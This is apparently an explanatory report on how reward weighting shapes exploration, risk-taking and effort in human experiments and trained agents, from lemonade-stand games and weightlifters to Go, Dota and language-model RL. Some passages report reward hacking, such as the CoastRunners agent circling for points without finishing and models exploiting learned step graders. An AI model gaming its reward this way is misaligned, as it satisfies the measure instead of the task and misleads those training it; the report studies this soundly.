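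The pay scheme might also have worked as a hint, since a player who earns nothing for the first ten periods could guess that the experimenters want exploration. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other players both profit-based schemes and let a die decide which one applied, so the players knew that their own scheme was not a hint. Of those assigned the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those assigned a share of all profits.

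Huang, Jiang and Li (2026) registered a repeat of the experiment in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. In March 2025 they planned to include at least 379 people in Shanghai, and in March 2026 they updated the plan to add at least 144 in Massachusetts. The updated entry describes the study as ongoing, with an end date in mid-April, and gives no results. For now, the main evidence comes from groups of about 50 people per scheme, plus the die-rolling test by the same researchers.

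### Care with the steps

The lemonade experiment also measured how carefully people worked. Each player had a table for recording choices, profits and customer hints. Players earned nothing for filling it in, but it made a systematic search easier. About 82% of players on the exploration contract kept careful records, compared with 55% of those on a fixed wage. Fixed-wage players also spent less time on each decision, averaging 24 seconds, compared with 31 for players on the exploration contract and 30 for those paid a share of all profits.

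The difference already appeared in the first ten periods, when neither the fixed-wage players nor those on the exploration contract earned anything immediately from higher profits. Careful notes in period 3 can raise profits in period 15, so a reward for later results was enough to motivate people to take care with earlier steps. Standard economic models of repeated effort leave out this learning, so they predict that people on the exploration contract will slack off until period 11.

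This fits the earlier calculation, in which a larger reward for success encourages whatever raises the chance of success. It isn't evidence that people will take care over steps that don't affect the result, such as leaving a colleague's files alone, because the lemonade stand had no such steps.

Some players on the fixed wage recorded everything and others recorded nothing, but 60% of the group still ended at the school. Ederer and Manso attribute the players' exploration to intrinsic motivation, which an agent trained on a flat reward would lack.

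### How much of this needs risk aversion

Players paid a share of all profits may have explored so little because exploring made their income less certain and they disliked risk. Ederer and Manso measured each player's risk aversion after the game. Among players paid a share of all profits, the more risk-averse half explored less and were less likely to end at the school. In the other two groups, risk aversion made no significant difference.

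But even the less risk-averse players did worse with a share of all profits than with the exploration contract, so risk aversion explains at most part of the difference. The players might also have been too pessimistic about what they would find elsewhere, since nobody told them the odds.

A second experiment removed that uncertainty. Thirty people played a two-period gold-prospecting game in which they could stay at home or dig at one of two mountains. Mountain 1 yielded 100 nuggets half the time. Mountain 2 was either rich and always yielded 100, or poor and always yielded nothing, so digging there once showed which it was. A trip to Mountain 1 cost the player 0.25 nuggets, and a trip to Mountain 2 cost 0.75.

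If Mountain 2 has a 35% chance of being rich, these are the averages for the sensible plans:

| Plan | Gold found | Player's income from 10% of both periods, after costs | Player's income from 10% of period 2 only, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain 1 twice | 100 | 9.50 | 4.50 |
| Home, then Mountain 1 | 50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Mountain 2, then stay if rich or switch if poor | 102.5 | 9.08 | 5.58 |

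A risk-neutral player should dig at Mountain 1 when paid a share of both periods, and explore Mountain 2 when paid a share of period 2 only. The players mostly did so. Only 9 of the 30 started at Mountain 2 when paid a share of both periods, compared with 24 when paid a share of period 2 only. Because the best plan changes even for a risk-neutral player, this effect could carry over to a trained agent.

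The size of the player's share matters too. Exploring finds 2.5 more nuggets than digging at Mountain 1 twice, but costs the player 0.675 more in trips. Giving the player more than 27% of the nuggets from both periods would therefore also make exploring the best plan. A designer can encourage exploration by increasing all the rewards relative to the penalty for each step, without removing the early rewards.

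Ignoring early results can lead to too much exploration. Exploring finds more gold than digging at Mountain 1 twice only if Mountain 2 has at least a one-in-three chance of being rich. But a player paid only a share of the gold from period 2 earns more by exploring whenever that chance is above one in six. At a chance of one in four, this player explores and finds 87.5 nuggets on average, compared with 100 from digging at Mountain 1 twice.

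When exploring has little prospect of success, the same scheme can lead players to do nothing. With a 5% chance that Mountain 2 was rich, 17 of the 30 players with a share of period 2 only stayed at home in the first period. Ederer and Manso calculated that an employer would earn about 59 nuggets from players who behaved this way, and 76 if the players had a share of both periods. An AI agent would have the same reason to do nothing early on if its steps carried a penalty.

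These experiments concern exploration within a single attempt. An agent that trained on the same lemonade stand thousands of times would learn to go to the school in period 1 and have no need to explore after that under any of the profit-based schemes. The comparison with people fits better when each attempt presents a new problem, as when a coding agent must decide whether to pursue the first plausible cause of an unfamiliar bug or investigate others. The experiments don't address how rewards affect what an agent tries over the course of training.

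### Dismissal after a bad start

Two more groups ran the lemonade stand on the exploration contract, but the game ended after period 10 for anyone who had made less than 800 francs in profit by then. Dismissed players received 250 francs in one group and nothing in the other. A player making 100 francs of profit per period in the second half would take home 500 francs, so dismissal would cost that player 500 francs without the payment and 250 with it.

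The threat of dismissal reduced exploration. In the first ten periods, players chose a location outside the business district 47% of the time, compared with 82% under the same contract without the threat. Adding a payment on dismissal raised the share to 59%. Among players who were not dismissed, 65% of those with the payment finished at the school, compared with 45% of those without it.

The effect of the threat is well supported, but the effect of the payment is less certain. The final figures leave out dismissed players, who were 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso compared every player's location at the end of the first half, the threat still had a clear effect, but the gain from the payment was no longer significant (p = 0.32). The increase in exploration from 47% to 59% includes all players, but it was only just significant at the 5% level.

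Players could reach the 800-franc threshold with the old recipe, and someone who expects to pass does best by avoiding risk. Ederer and Manso note that their prediction depends on this choice of threshold. If the old recipe had earned too little to reach it, playing safe would have guaranteed dismissal, and the same threat should have pushed players to explore.

Risk aversion strengthened the effect here too, but a risk-neutral agent would also respond to the threat. If a training program stops an attempt after a poor start, the agent loses all the rewards it could have earned later. A designer who stops weak attempts early to save computation may therefore discourage strategies that start slowly.

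### Contestants who design their own gambles

Contests are harder to predict because the best gamble depends on what rivals do. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who all have the same average score $\mu$ and can choose any spread of non-negative scores around it. Taking more risk doesn't change a contestant's average score, so only the prizes give a reason to take or avoid it.

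With one prize and $n$ contestants, the solution is short. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a given rival scores below $x$. A contestant with score $x$ beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $F(x)^{n-1}$. If extra points raised this probability more at some scores than at others, contestants could gain by rearranging their gambles, so in equilibrium it has to rise in a straight line. Equally good contestants each win with probability $1/n$ on average, which fixes the slope:

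$$F(x)^{n-1}=\frac{x}{n\mu}$$

When only the highest score wins a prize, two contestants who each average 9 spread their scores evenly between 0 and 18. Four contestants with the same average use a range from 0 to 36, and half of their scores fall below 4.5 because they give up most ordinary scores for a small chance of a very high one. If everyone except the lowest scorer of the four wins the same prize, the range shrinks to between 0 and 12, and half the scores are above 10.5.

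Under the one-half rule, contestants seek risk when fewer than half of them win and avoid it when more than half do. The rule comes from models in which the spread of scores must be symmetric. Fang and colleagues find that when contestants can also choose lopsided gambles, the amount of risk changes gradually with the share of winners. At one half, the typical gamble switches from a small chance of a very high score to a small chance of a very low one.

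Their model also predicts that contestants take more risk when prizes are more unequal, with each prize measured by how much it exceeds the lowest one. Suppose four prizes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Moving 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one changes them to 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. The prizes themselves are now more equal, but contestants lose less by coming last, and the model predicts that they take more risk. Adding contestants without adding winners should also increase risk-taking.

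To test this, Fang and colleagues recruited 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a gamble by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. A budget kept the average score at 9 or below. The computer then drew a score from each gamble and awarded the prizes by rank. Groups played 20 rounds, one of which counted for money.

| Prizes, lowest to highest | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
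|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The five four-player contests all have the same total prize money, and their observed spreads are in the predicted order. Two of the gaps between neighbouring rows, 5.9 against 5.4 and 4.1 against 3.8, are not statistically significant. Adding two players and two losing prizes to the two-player contest raised the spread from 6.2 to 9.2, as predicted.

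The failed prediction was that scores would spread out more when a contest grew but the share of winners stayed the same. A player has to finish in the top half whether there is one winner among two players or three among six, but with more rivals the score needed is easier to predict. Players then have a reason to aim just above it. If everyone does so, the score needed rises, so in equilibrium players avoid the middle and choose scores that are clearly high or clearly low. The model predicted that the spread would increase from 5.2 with two players to 6.8 with six, but in the experiment it was 6.2 and 6.0, with no significant difference. Players in the larger contest did avoid the middle slightly more, but they also chose fewer extreme scores above the range that the model predicts.

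A risk-neutral agent would face the same incentives as the students, so unequal prizes and extra rivals could affect agents that train against one another in the same way. It is less clear whether training would find the predicted gambles. If all its rivals already use the equilibrium spread, an agent does equally well with any gamble within the same range. It then has no reason to keep to the equilibrium, and a group of agents might keep shifting between strategies.

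The experiment also had no group that earned money for each point, so it shows how risk-taking changes from one set of prizes to another, but not whether contests lead to more risk than ordinary pay. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, made that comparison with a real-effort task. When people knew nothing about how others were doing, they took significantly less risk under pay by relative performance than under non-competitive pay. The effect depended heavily on information about other people's choices and results. Pay by rank is therefore not enough to predict more gambling, because contestants may need to know that they are behind.

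### Fund managers at midyear

Investment funds compete in something like a yearly tournament, and managers can check their rank throughout the year. New money goes disproportionately to the top-ranked funds, and managers often earn more when their fund grows. The reward therefore rises most steeply near the top of the rankings, which should encourage managers who are behind to gamble.

The best-known evidence comes from two studies of American mutual funds, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997). According to Genakos and Pagliero's *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), both found that funds with relatively poor results by midyear increased their volatility afterwards.

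However, Fang and colleagues cite a study by Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) in which the risk of losing their jobs led fund managers to take less risk. They also cite a study by Kim (2019), which found that a top rank became less of an advantage in attracting money between 2000 and 2008, and that funds took less risk over the same period. The theory predicts this, but much else changed in financial markets in those years, so this is weak evidence that the first change caused the second.

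Experiments can separate the effect of rank from the state of the market. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals make investment decisions. Those who were behind took more risk, both when their pay depended on rank and when they only saw a ranking. A ranking alone affects people because they care about status. A trained agent would respond to a ranking only if its rewards depended on rank or if it had picked up the habit elsewhere in its training.

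### Weightlifters

With fund records, researchers have to infer how much risk a manager intended to take from the volatility of the results. Weightlifters, by contrast, announce each weight before they try to lift it, which allowed Genakos and Pagliero to measure intended risk separately from performance. They used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

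Each athlete has six attempts, three at each of two types of lift. The final score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift of each type. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier. It would add more to the score if lifted, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Ranks change a lot during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks in the same event.

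Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place. The weights they announced rose as they dropped to sixth, then fell, and from about seventeenth place were no different from a leader's. In sixth place, an athlete announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

The details fit the theory of pass marks well. The largest changes between neighbouring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth, where an athlete in third has a medal to protect and one in fourth has little to lose. Athletes also announced about 1.2 kilograms more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and about 1.2 kilograms less when it was the other way round.

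The decline after sixth place may occur because gambling helps less the further behind someone is. Under the earlier bell-curve formula, someone 60 points short who raises the standard deviation from 5 to 20 increases the chance of passing only from practically zero to 0.1%. Any other concern, such as finishing fifteenth instead of twentieth, can outweigh so small a gain. A trained agent with a single all-or-nothing reward has no such concern, so its best policy would be to gamble however far behind it is. But an improvement that small would be hard to detect in training, and even a small reward for partial success could make playing safe the better policy.

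Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes performed worse near the top of the ranking. The same athlete attempting the same weight was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. This pattern appears only in comparisons that account for ability, because the best athletes lift more reliably and are usually near the top.

Genakos and Pagliero favour psychological pressure as the explanation. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since adjusting for the total weight an athlete had already attempted hardly changed the result. Athletes also did worse at more prestigious events. Among those who competed at both the European Championships and the Olympics or World Championships in the same year, the success rate was about 9 percentage points lower at the Olympics or World Championships. Coaches interviewed for the study also said that athletes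 do better in training than in competition. But the records contain no direct measure of pressure, so this remains an interpretation.

If pressure is the cause, a larger prize can make a person perform worse even when it makes them try harder. The reward calculations for artificial agents don't include this effect. Rewards change an agent's policy during training, and a trained agent that no longer receives rewards can't become nervous about their size. The weightlifters' choice of weights is therefore a better guide to how such an agent might behave than their failures under pressure.

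## Experiments on simulated agents: games, mazes and robots

Trained agents provide a more direct test of the reward calculations than people do. The best-known examples are game-playing programs from 2016 to 2019, which are old by AI standards but have rewards simple enough to analyse.

### Winning by half a point

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its training rewarded winning, regardless of the margin. Some of its moves puzzled commentators because they seemed to give up points for nothing. Irpan (2016) explained in a blog post during the match that such a program maximizes only its chance of winning.

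Giving up points can make a win safer. By the earlier bell-curve formula, a player with an expected lead of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10 wins 84% of the time, while a player with an expected lead of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 wins 99%. But AlphaGo also gave up points when doing so made the win no safer. In games against itself, the winning side often let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point, the smallest possible margin, over the last twenty moves. The win was already certain, so every move that kept it had the same value.

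KataGo, a later Go program, has a reason to care about the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added a score term to the reward for winning, mainly to make the program more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. If $x$ is the final lead, the total is

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is KataGo's estimated lead when it starts searching for a move, $b$ is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized one), and $c$ is the weight on the score. Wu set $c$ to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Because the curve is always steepest at the estimated lead, an extra point still matters when KataGo is far ahead.

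With the score term weighted at 0.4, one point more than expected is worth about 0.013. The difference between winning and losing is 2, so a percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo should therefore give up at most about two thirds of a percentage point of winning chance for one more point. The score term can outweigh small differences in winning chance, but it changes the best strategy only slightly.

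Wu made the curve level off so that KataGo wouldn't gamble on unlikely, large gains. The first 10 points above the expected lead add 0.12 to the score term, but going from 90 to 100 above it adds only 0.005. A move that gains 90 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 10 breaks even in points but lowers the average score term by 0.08. The same curve gives little weight to rare, large losses. A move that gains 10 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses 90 therefore raises the average score term by 0.08. The reward for winning usually keeps KataGo from taking that gamble, since a player who loses 90 points will probably lose the game.

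KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. These predictions aren't rewards, so they don't change which move is best. They help with credit assignment, because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. Wu found that the predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even in training runs that reached the level of human professionals. A designer can therefore give an agent denser feedback without changing its rewards.

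### Early attacks in StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how a reward for winning can favour gambles at first. It trained in a league of agents that played against one another. DeepMind reported in 2019 that early agents favoured risky rushes, which put nearly everything into a very early attack. Later agents abandoned these for other strategies, such as building a stronger economy.

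This probably happened because more agents in the league learned to defend against rushes. A rush often beats an opponent that can't defend, but it leaves the attacker far behind if it fails, so rushing became a worse way to win. A designer who sees an agent gambling in a contest may therefore need to give it better opponents rather than different rewards.

### OpenAI Five with and without step rewards

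OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the world champions and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. It trained with rewards for winning and for many other events, and all the rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play.

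| Event | Reward at the start | Reward after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | 1.3 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 1.3 |
| The hero's own death | −1 | −0.2 |

The shrinking rewards kept training from concentrating on the end of the game, when heroes are powerful and everything happens on a larger scale. They also made winning count for more, relative to any one event, as the game went on.

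Early in a game, the reward for winning had almost no direct effect. In the standard version that Berner and colleagues used for comparison, discounting reduced a reward three minutes away to about 37% of its value. A win 30 minutes away was therefore worth about 0.0002 in reward, less than the agent received for a single piece of gold. The agent's early play depended on whether the step rewards encouraged actions that lead to winning.

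Berner and colleagues modelled the step rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but noted that its guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold. Other details helped to keep the step rewards from distorting play. Each hero's reward was reduced by the average reward of the enemy team, so two teams that peacefully collected equal amounts of gold gained nothing by it. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned a large reward.

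Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version rewarded only for whether it won or lost. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. A gap of 10 points means the stronger side wins about 85% of games. The win-only version reached 155, which surprised them, but it needed far more practice than the version with step rewards to reach the same level. After watching its games, they thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, when actions are closest to the reward.

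The win-only version also discounted future rewards much less, so a win 30 minutes away kept about 61% of its value. Without that change, the agent could hardly have learned anything from the opening, but the difference between the versions can't be attributed to the step rewards alone as a result. The experiment also doesn't show whether the win-only version would have caught up with enough training.

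### Collecting points and never finishing

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average because the rewards favoured circling over finishing.

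Adding a reward for the final result doesn't help if it is too small. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research environment based on a simple strategy game, gives 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit the agent produces, and 1 for each resource it harvests or valid attack it issues. As the paper acknowledges, an agent can therefore earn more from these activities than from winning; three combat units alone earn 12. Its designers avoided a much larger reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning worse. They recorded wins and losses separately, which would reveal an agent that collected rewards without winning.

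Large step rewards are safe in a task where the agent can't collect them without making progress. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to lift single molecules out of a layer on a silver surface with the tip of a microscope. The agent earned 1 for success, lost 1 if the bond between tip and molecule broke, and earned 0.01 for every other step. A successful lift takes about 140 steps. With the discount factor of 0.97, the step rewards on a successful lift are worth a total of about 0.33 at the start, while the reward for success is worth 0.014.

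The step weight is thus about 96%. The step rewards resemble the survival points that ruined Pacman's play, but every move available to this agent raises the tip by a tenth of an ångström, so it can't survive without getting closer to the goal. The rewards also make it prefer paths on which it got far before the bond broke. Leinen and colleagues didn't test the agent without step rewards, so the effect of these rewards on learning speed is unknown.

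They tested a way of making the agent more cautious during training by giving the worst actions at each position extra weight, so that a broken bond lowered the estimated value of positions well before the break. Without this, the agent tended to fail repeatedly in nearly the same place. In simulation, the standard agent typically needed more than 150 attempts to succeed. Cautious training, combined with a learned model of the task, made it much faster. But an agent that simply stayed as far as possible from every earlier break was too cautious and never reached the goal, because the rule led it into dead ends.

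### Sparse and dense rewards on the same task

A more recent experiment compared two reward schemes on one task. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up crystals by looking at X-ray patterns and choosing how to rotate the crystal. Both schemes gave 100 for coming within five degrees of the target. The dense scheme also rewarded each step by

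$$R_t=\frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle to the nearest target after step $t$. The scheme that Oppliger and colleagues call sparse gave −1 for every step instead, which is really a dense reward but an uninformative one.

The agent learned more slowly with the flat penalty but reached the same performance by the end of training, as one would expect if the step rewards changed only the learning. It helps that the dense scheme has no loophole to exploit. Dividing by $\sqrt{t}$ stops the rewards from cancelling exactly, so an agent that makes progress at step 1 and undoes it at step 4 keeps half of the reward it earned. But because the divisor keeps growing, the step rewards cannot total more than 100, and the agent gets closest to that total by approaching the target quickly and staying near it.

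An agent's settings can also affect how much it depends on frequent rewards. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) built a set of small artificial tasks that reward certain sequences of situations, and varied the share of possible sequences that earned a reward. One agent's score rose in proportion to this share, but the scores of the other agents in the same collection did not. The researchers found that this agent kept taking random actions at a fixed rate, whereas the others took fewer as they learned. Random actions probably do less harm when many sequences earn a reward, because the agent can easily end up on another rewarded sequence.

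This comparison differs from the one with crystals because rewarding more sequences gives the agent more ways to succeed, which makes the task itself easier. Rajan and colleagues also delayed the rewards in several Atari games, which changes when the agent receives them but not what they are for. Scores fell most in Qbert and often didn't fall at all in Breakout. The researchers suspect that Breakout already has long delays between an action and its reward, so adding a little more makes less difference.

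Dense rewards may also reduce what an agent learns about the rest of its environment. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to test this with children aged four to six, who moved through a maze on a screen. Some had only a goal to find, while others also had a trail of small rewards leading to it. The children then looked for the goal a second time, and a third time with the best route blocked. Kosoy and colleagues expected the children with the trail to explore less and then struggle when the route was blocked.

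In the early data, children with the trail explored less, as predicted, but they did no worse once the route was blocked. Kosoy and colleagues were still collecting data and gave no figures for this experiment. They expected artificial agents to struggle in the last phase, and some never to find the goal, but they reported no results for agents.

Their other maze experiment, also preliminary, suggests that exploring can help later. Children first wandered freely and then searched the same maze for a goal. Those who had explored most, covering up to 71% of the maze, needed 66 steps on average to find the goal, compared with 95 for those who had explored only about 22%. But the children chose how much to explore, so those who explored most may simply have been better at mazes.

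### Crashes as step rewards are added

Few experiments measure how an agent's risk-taking changes with its rewards. Most report only how often the agent succeeds and how fast it learns. The lava experiment described earlier is an exception because it counted deaths. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) is another because it reports crash rates for simulated cars at junctions without traffic lights.

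Three driving agents received the same rewards for how a trip ended: up to 50 for arriving, −50 for leaving the road, between −25 and −50 for a collision depending on speed, and nothing for running out of time. They differed only in their rewards along the way. The basic agent had rewards for progress and penalties for breaking traffic rules. The second also had penalties for poor lane-keeping, the wrong speed and jerky driving. The third had all of these plus a risk penalty, which grew as the car came too close to others, allowing for their speeds and braking distances.

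| Rewards along the way | Traffic | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Standard deviation of total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and rules | Half | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 2.86 |
| With driving style | Half | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 1.98 |
| With style and risk | Half | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 1.53 |
| Progress and rules | Full | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.91 |
| With driving style | Full | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.43 |
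| With style and risk | Full | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 1.82 |

What the step rewards measured mattered more than how many there were. The penalties for driving style almost stopped cars from leaving the road, but they didn't reduce collisions in full traffic. The risk penalty cut collisions by more than a third, although more cars then left the road, perhaps to avoid other cars. The cars didn't become safer just by driving very slowly, since the agent with the risk penalty averaged 2.78 metres per second in full traffic, compared with 2.91 for the agent with only the driving-style penalties.

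The total reward also varied less from trip to trip. Crashes are among the worst outcomes, so having fewer of them would reduce this variation even if the agent had no separate preference for predictable results.

Even the safest agent crashed on a fifth of its trips in half traffic. The end-of-trip rewards justify a lot of risk, because an agent gets 50 for arriving and −50 for a collision at full speed. Even without any reward for progress, driving therefore beats waiting whenever the chance of a crash is below one half. But in full traffic, the basic agent took more risk than these rewards alone would justify. Its end-of-trip rewards averaged −13 at best, while it would have lost nothing by waiting until time ran out. Either the rewards for progress made up the difference, or training hadn't found the best policy.

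Abouelazm and colleagues kept the weight on the final result at 50 throughout, so they didn't test how changing it would affect the crash rate. Raising this weight would make progress rewards matter less, but the break-even point would stay at one half unless the designer increased only the crash penalty.

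## Experiments on language models: varying the weight on the steps

Several 2026 studies of language models changed the weight on the steps while keeping everything else the same, which few of the experiments on games and robots did. The best-known earlier work compared step feedback with outcome feedback but did not mix the two in varying proportions.

### What the early studies compared

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared ways of training a model on grade-school maths. Feedback on the final answer alone led to about the same accuracy as feedback on the steps, with fewer human labels. But the models made fewer reasoning errors when the feedback came from judgements of the steps, or from a learned reward model that imitated them.

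*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared verifiers, which are models that grade solutions. One verifier was trained on whether final answers were right, and another on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. For each problem, each verifier picked one solution from as many as 1,860 written by another model. The step-trained verifier picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, and the outcome-trained one did so for 72%.

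The model that wrote those solutions did not learn from either verifier. A verifier that chooses well among ordinary solutions may still provide a poor reward, because training pushes a model toward solutions that the verifier overrates.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final result and the required format. The model's success rate on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek had also tried learned graders for the steps, but gave them up because steps were hard to define and grade, and because a learned grader can lead to reward hacking. So outcome rewards can be enough when a program can check the answer and the model already succeeds sometimes.

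### Four sweeps

The newer studies trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated the training with different weights on the steps.

In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) trained a model on maths and tool use. A second language model graded each part of a solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric for the skill involved. For example, if c must be a whole number and a solution concludes that c < 44.75 without adding that c is at most 44, it scores 2. The reward was a weighted average of these grades and the final result.

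*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps. The researchers mixed two ways of crediting a step. Episode-level credit gives every step in an attempt essentially the same score, based on the final result. Step-level credit judges a step by how well the attempt went from there, compared with other attempts that had received the same observation.

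*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimated how likely the right answer was, given everything the agent had found so far. The agent earned credit when that probability rose and lost credit when it fell. In *EIBench*, the step rewards came from changes in a simulated partner's mood and trust after each reply.

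| Study | Model | Task | Scores by weight on the steps | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ferraro | Qwen3-4B | AIME25 (maths) | 0.1: 51.7; 0.3: 63.3; 0.5: 51.7; 0.7: 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Jiang and Ferraro | Qwen3-4B | MATH500 (maths) | 0.1: 92.1; 0.3: 95.8; 0.5: 91.0; 0.7: 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Jiang and Ferraro | Qwen3-4B | BFCL (tool use) | 0.1: 33.3; 0.3: 51.3; 0.5: 36.1; 0.7: 29.9 | 33.0 |
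| The ALFWorld study | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Household tasks | 0: 85.94; 0.25: 91.20; 0.5: 93.05; 0.75: 92.41; 1: 84.60 | – |
| *EIBench* | Qwen3-8B | Emotional conversations | 0: −4.9; 15: +22.4; best at 10 to 15, lower at 20 | −22.4 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 0: 30.0; 1: 33.6; 3: 35.6; two larger values: 34.5, then 31.1 | 7.2 |

The weights in these experiments are not on a common scale. In the maths, tool-use and household experiments, the weights on steps and result add up to 1. In the conversation and search experiments, the weight on the result is fixed and a coefficient multiplies the step scores. Tao and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.2 for their main run, but that run scored 35.6, the same as the run with a coefficient of 3 in their sweep, so the two coefficients are presumably in different units.

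All these scores measure success, not risk. In *EIBench*, where the scale runs from −100 to +100, an average of +22.4 could come from conversations that all end slightly better than they began, or from 61% complete successes and 39% complete failures. A change in the step weight could move an agent from one pattern to the other without changing the average.

### How a mixed reward becomes a training signal

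The simplest method mixes the scores first and then applies GRPO. If $S_i$ is the average step score in attempt $i$, $O_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $w$ is the weight on the steps, the reward is

$$R_i = w\,S_i + (1-w)\,O_i$$

Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, only differences between attempts count. If all attempts at a problem have the same step score, that score has no effect, however large its weight. A rough measure of the effective weight therefore includes the spread of each score within the group:

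$$w_{\text{eff}}=\frac{w\,\sigma_S}{w\,\sigma_S+(1-w)\,\sigma_O}$$

Suppose the nominal weight on the steps is 0.3 and the step scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the attempts succeed, $\sigma_O$ is 0.5 and the effective weight on the steps is about 0.08. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the effective weight is 0.125. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, it is 1. In that case, GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny differences in step scores to the size of an ordinary success or failure.

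The same nominal weight can thus have different effects on different problems and at different stages of training. The agent learns only to get higher grades for its steps on problems it never solves, but it learns almost entirely from results on problems it solves half the time.

The weight can determine whether a right answer counts as good or bad. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 107 million parameters on logic puzzles, such as working out who owns an object after a series of gifts and sales. A program checked every step. A wrong answer earned 0, and a right answer earned 0.2, or 1 if every step was also correct. They chose this step weight of 0.8 after testing different ratios.

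They used groups of six attempts. Suppose two are wrong, three are right but contain a flawed step, and one is fully correct:

| Attempt | Advantage at step weight 0.2 | Advantage at step weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −1.39 | −0.78 |
| Right answer, flawed step | +0.57 | −0.20 |
| Right answer, all steps correct | +1.06 | +2.16 |

At a weight of 0.8, training discourages the right answers with a flawed step. But if no attempt in the group is fully correct, any weight below 1 has the same effect. With three wrong answers and three right answers with flawed steps, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether a right answer earns 0.2 or 0.8. At a weight of exactly 1, the right answers with flawed steps earn nothing, just like the wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from this group.

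### Why centring the step scores helps

*EIBench* divides only the final score by the group's standard deviation and adds the step scores afterwards. A reply's step score is half the drop in the partner's negative emotion plus half the rise in trust, divided by 100. A reply that lowers anger by 5 points and raises trust by 3 scores 0.04. The advantage for the final result is typically around 1, which is why the coefficient has to be so large.

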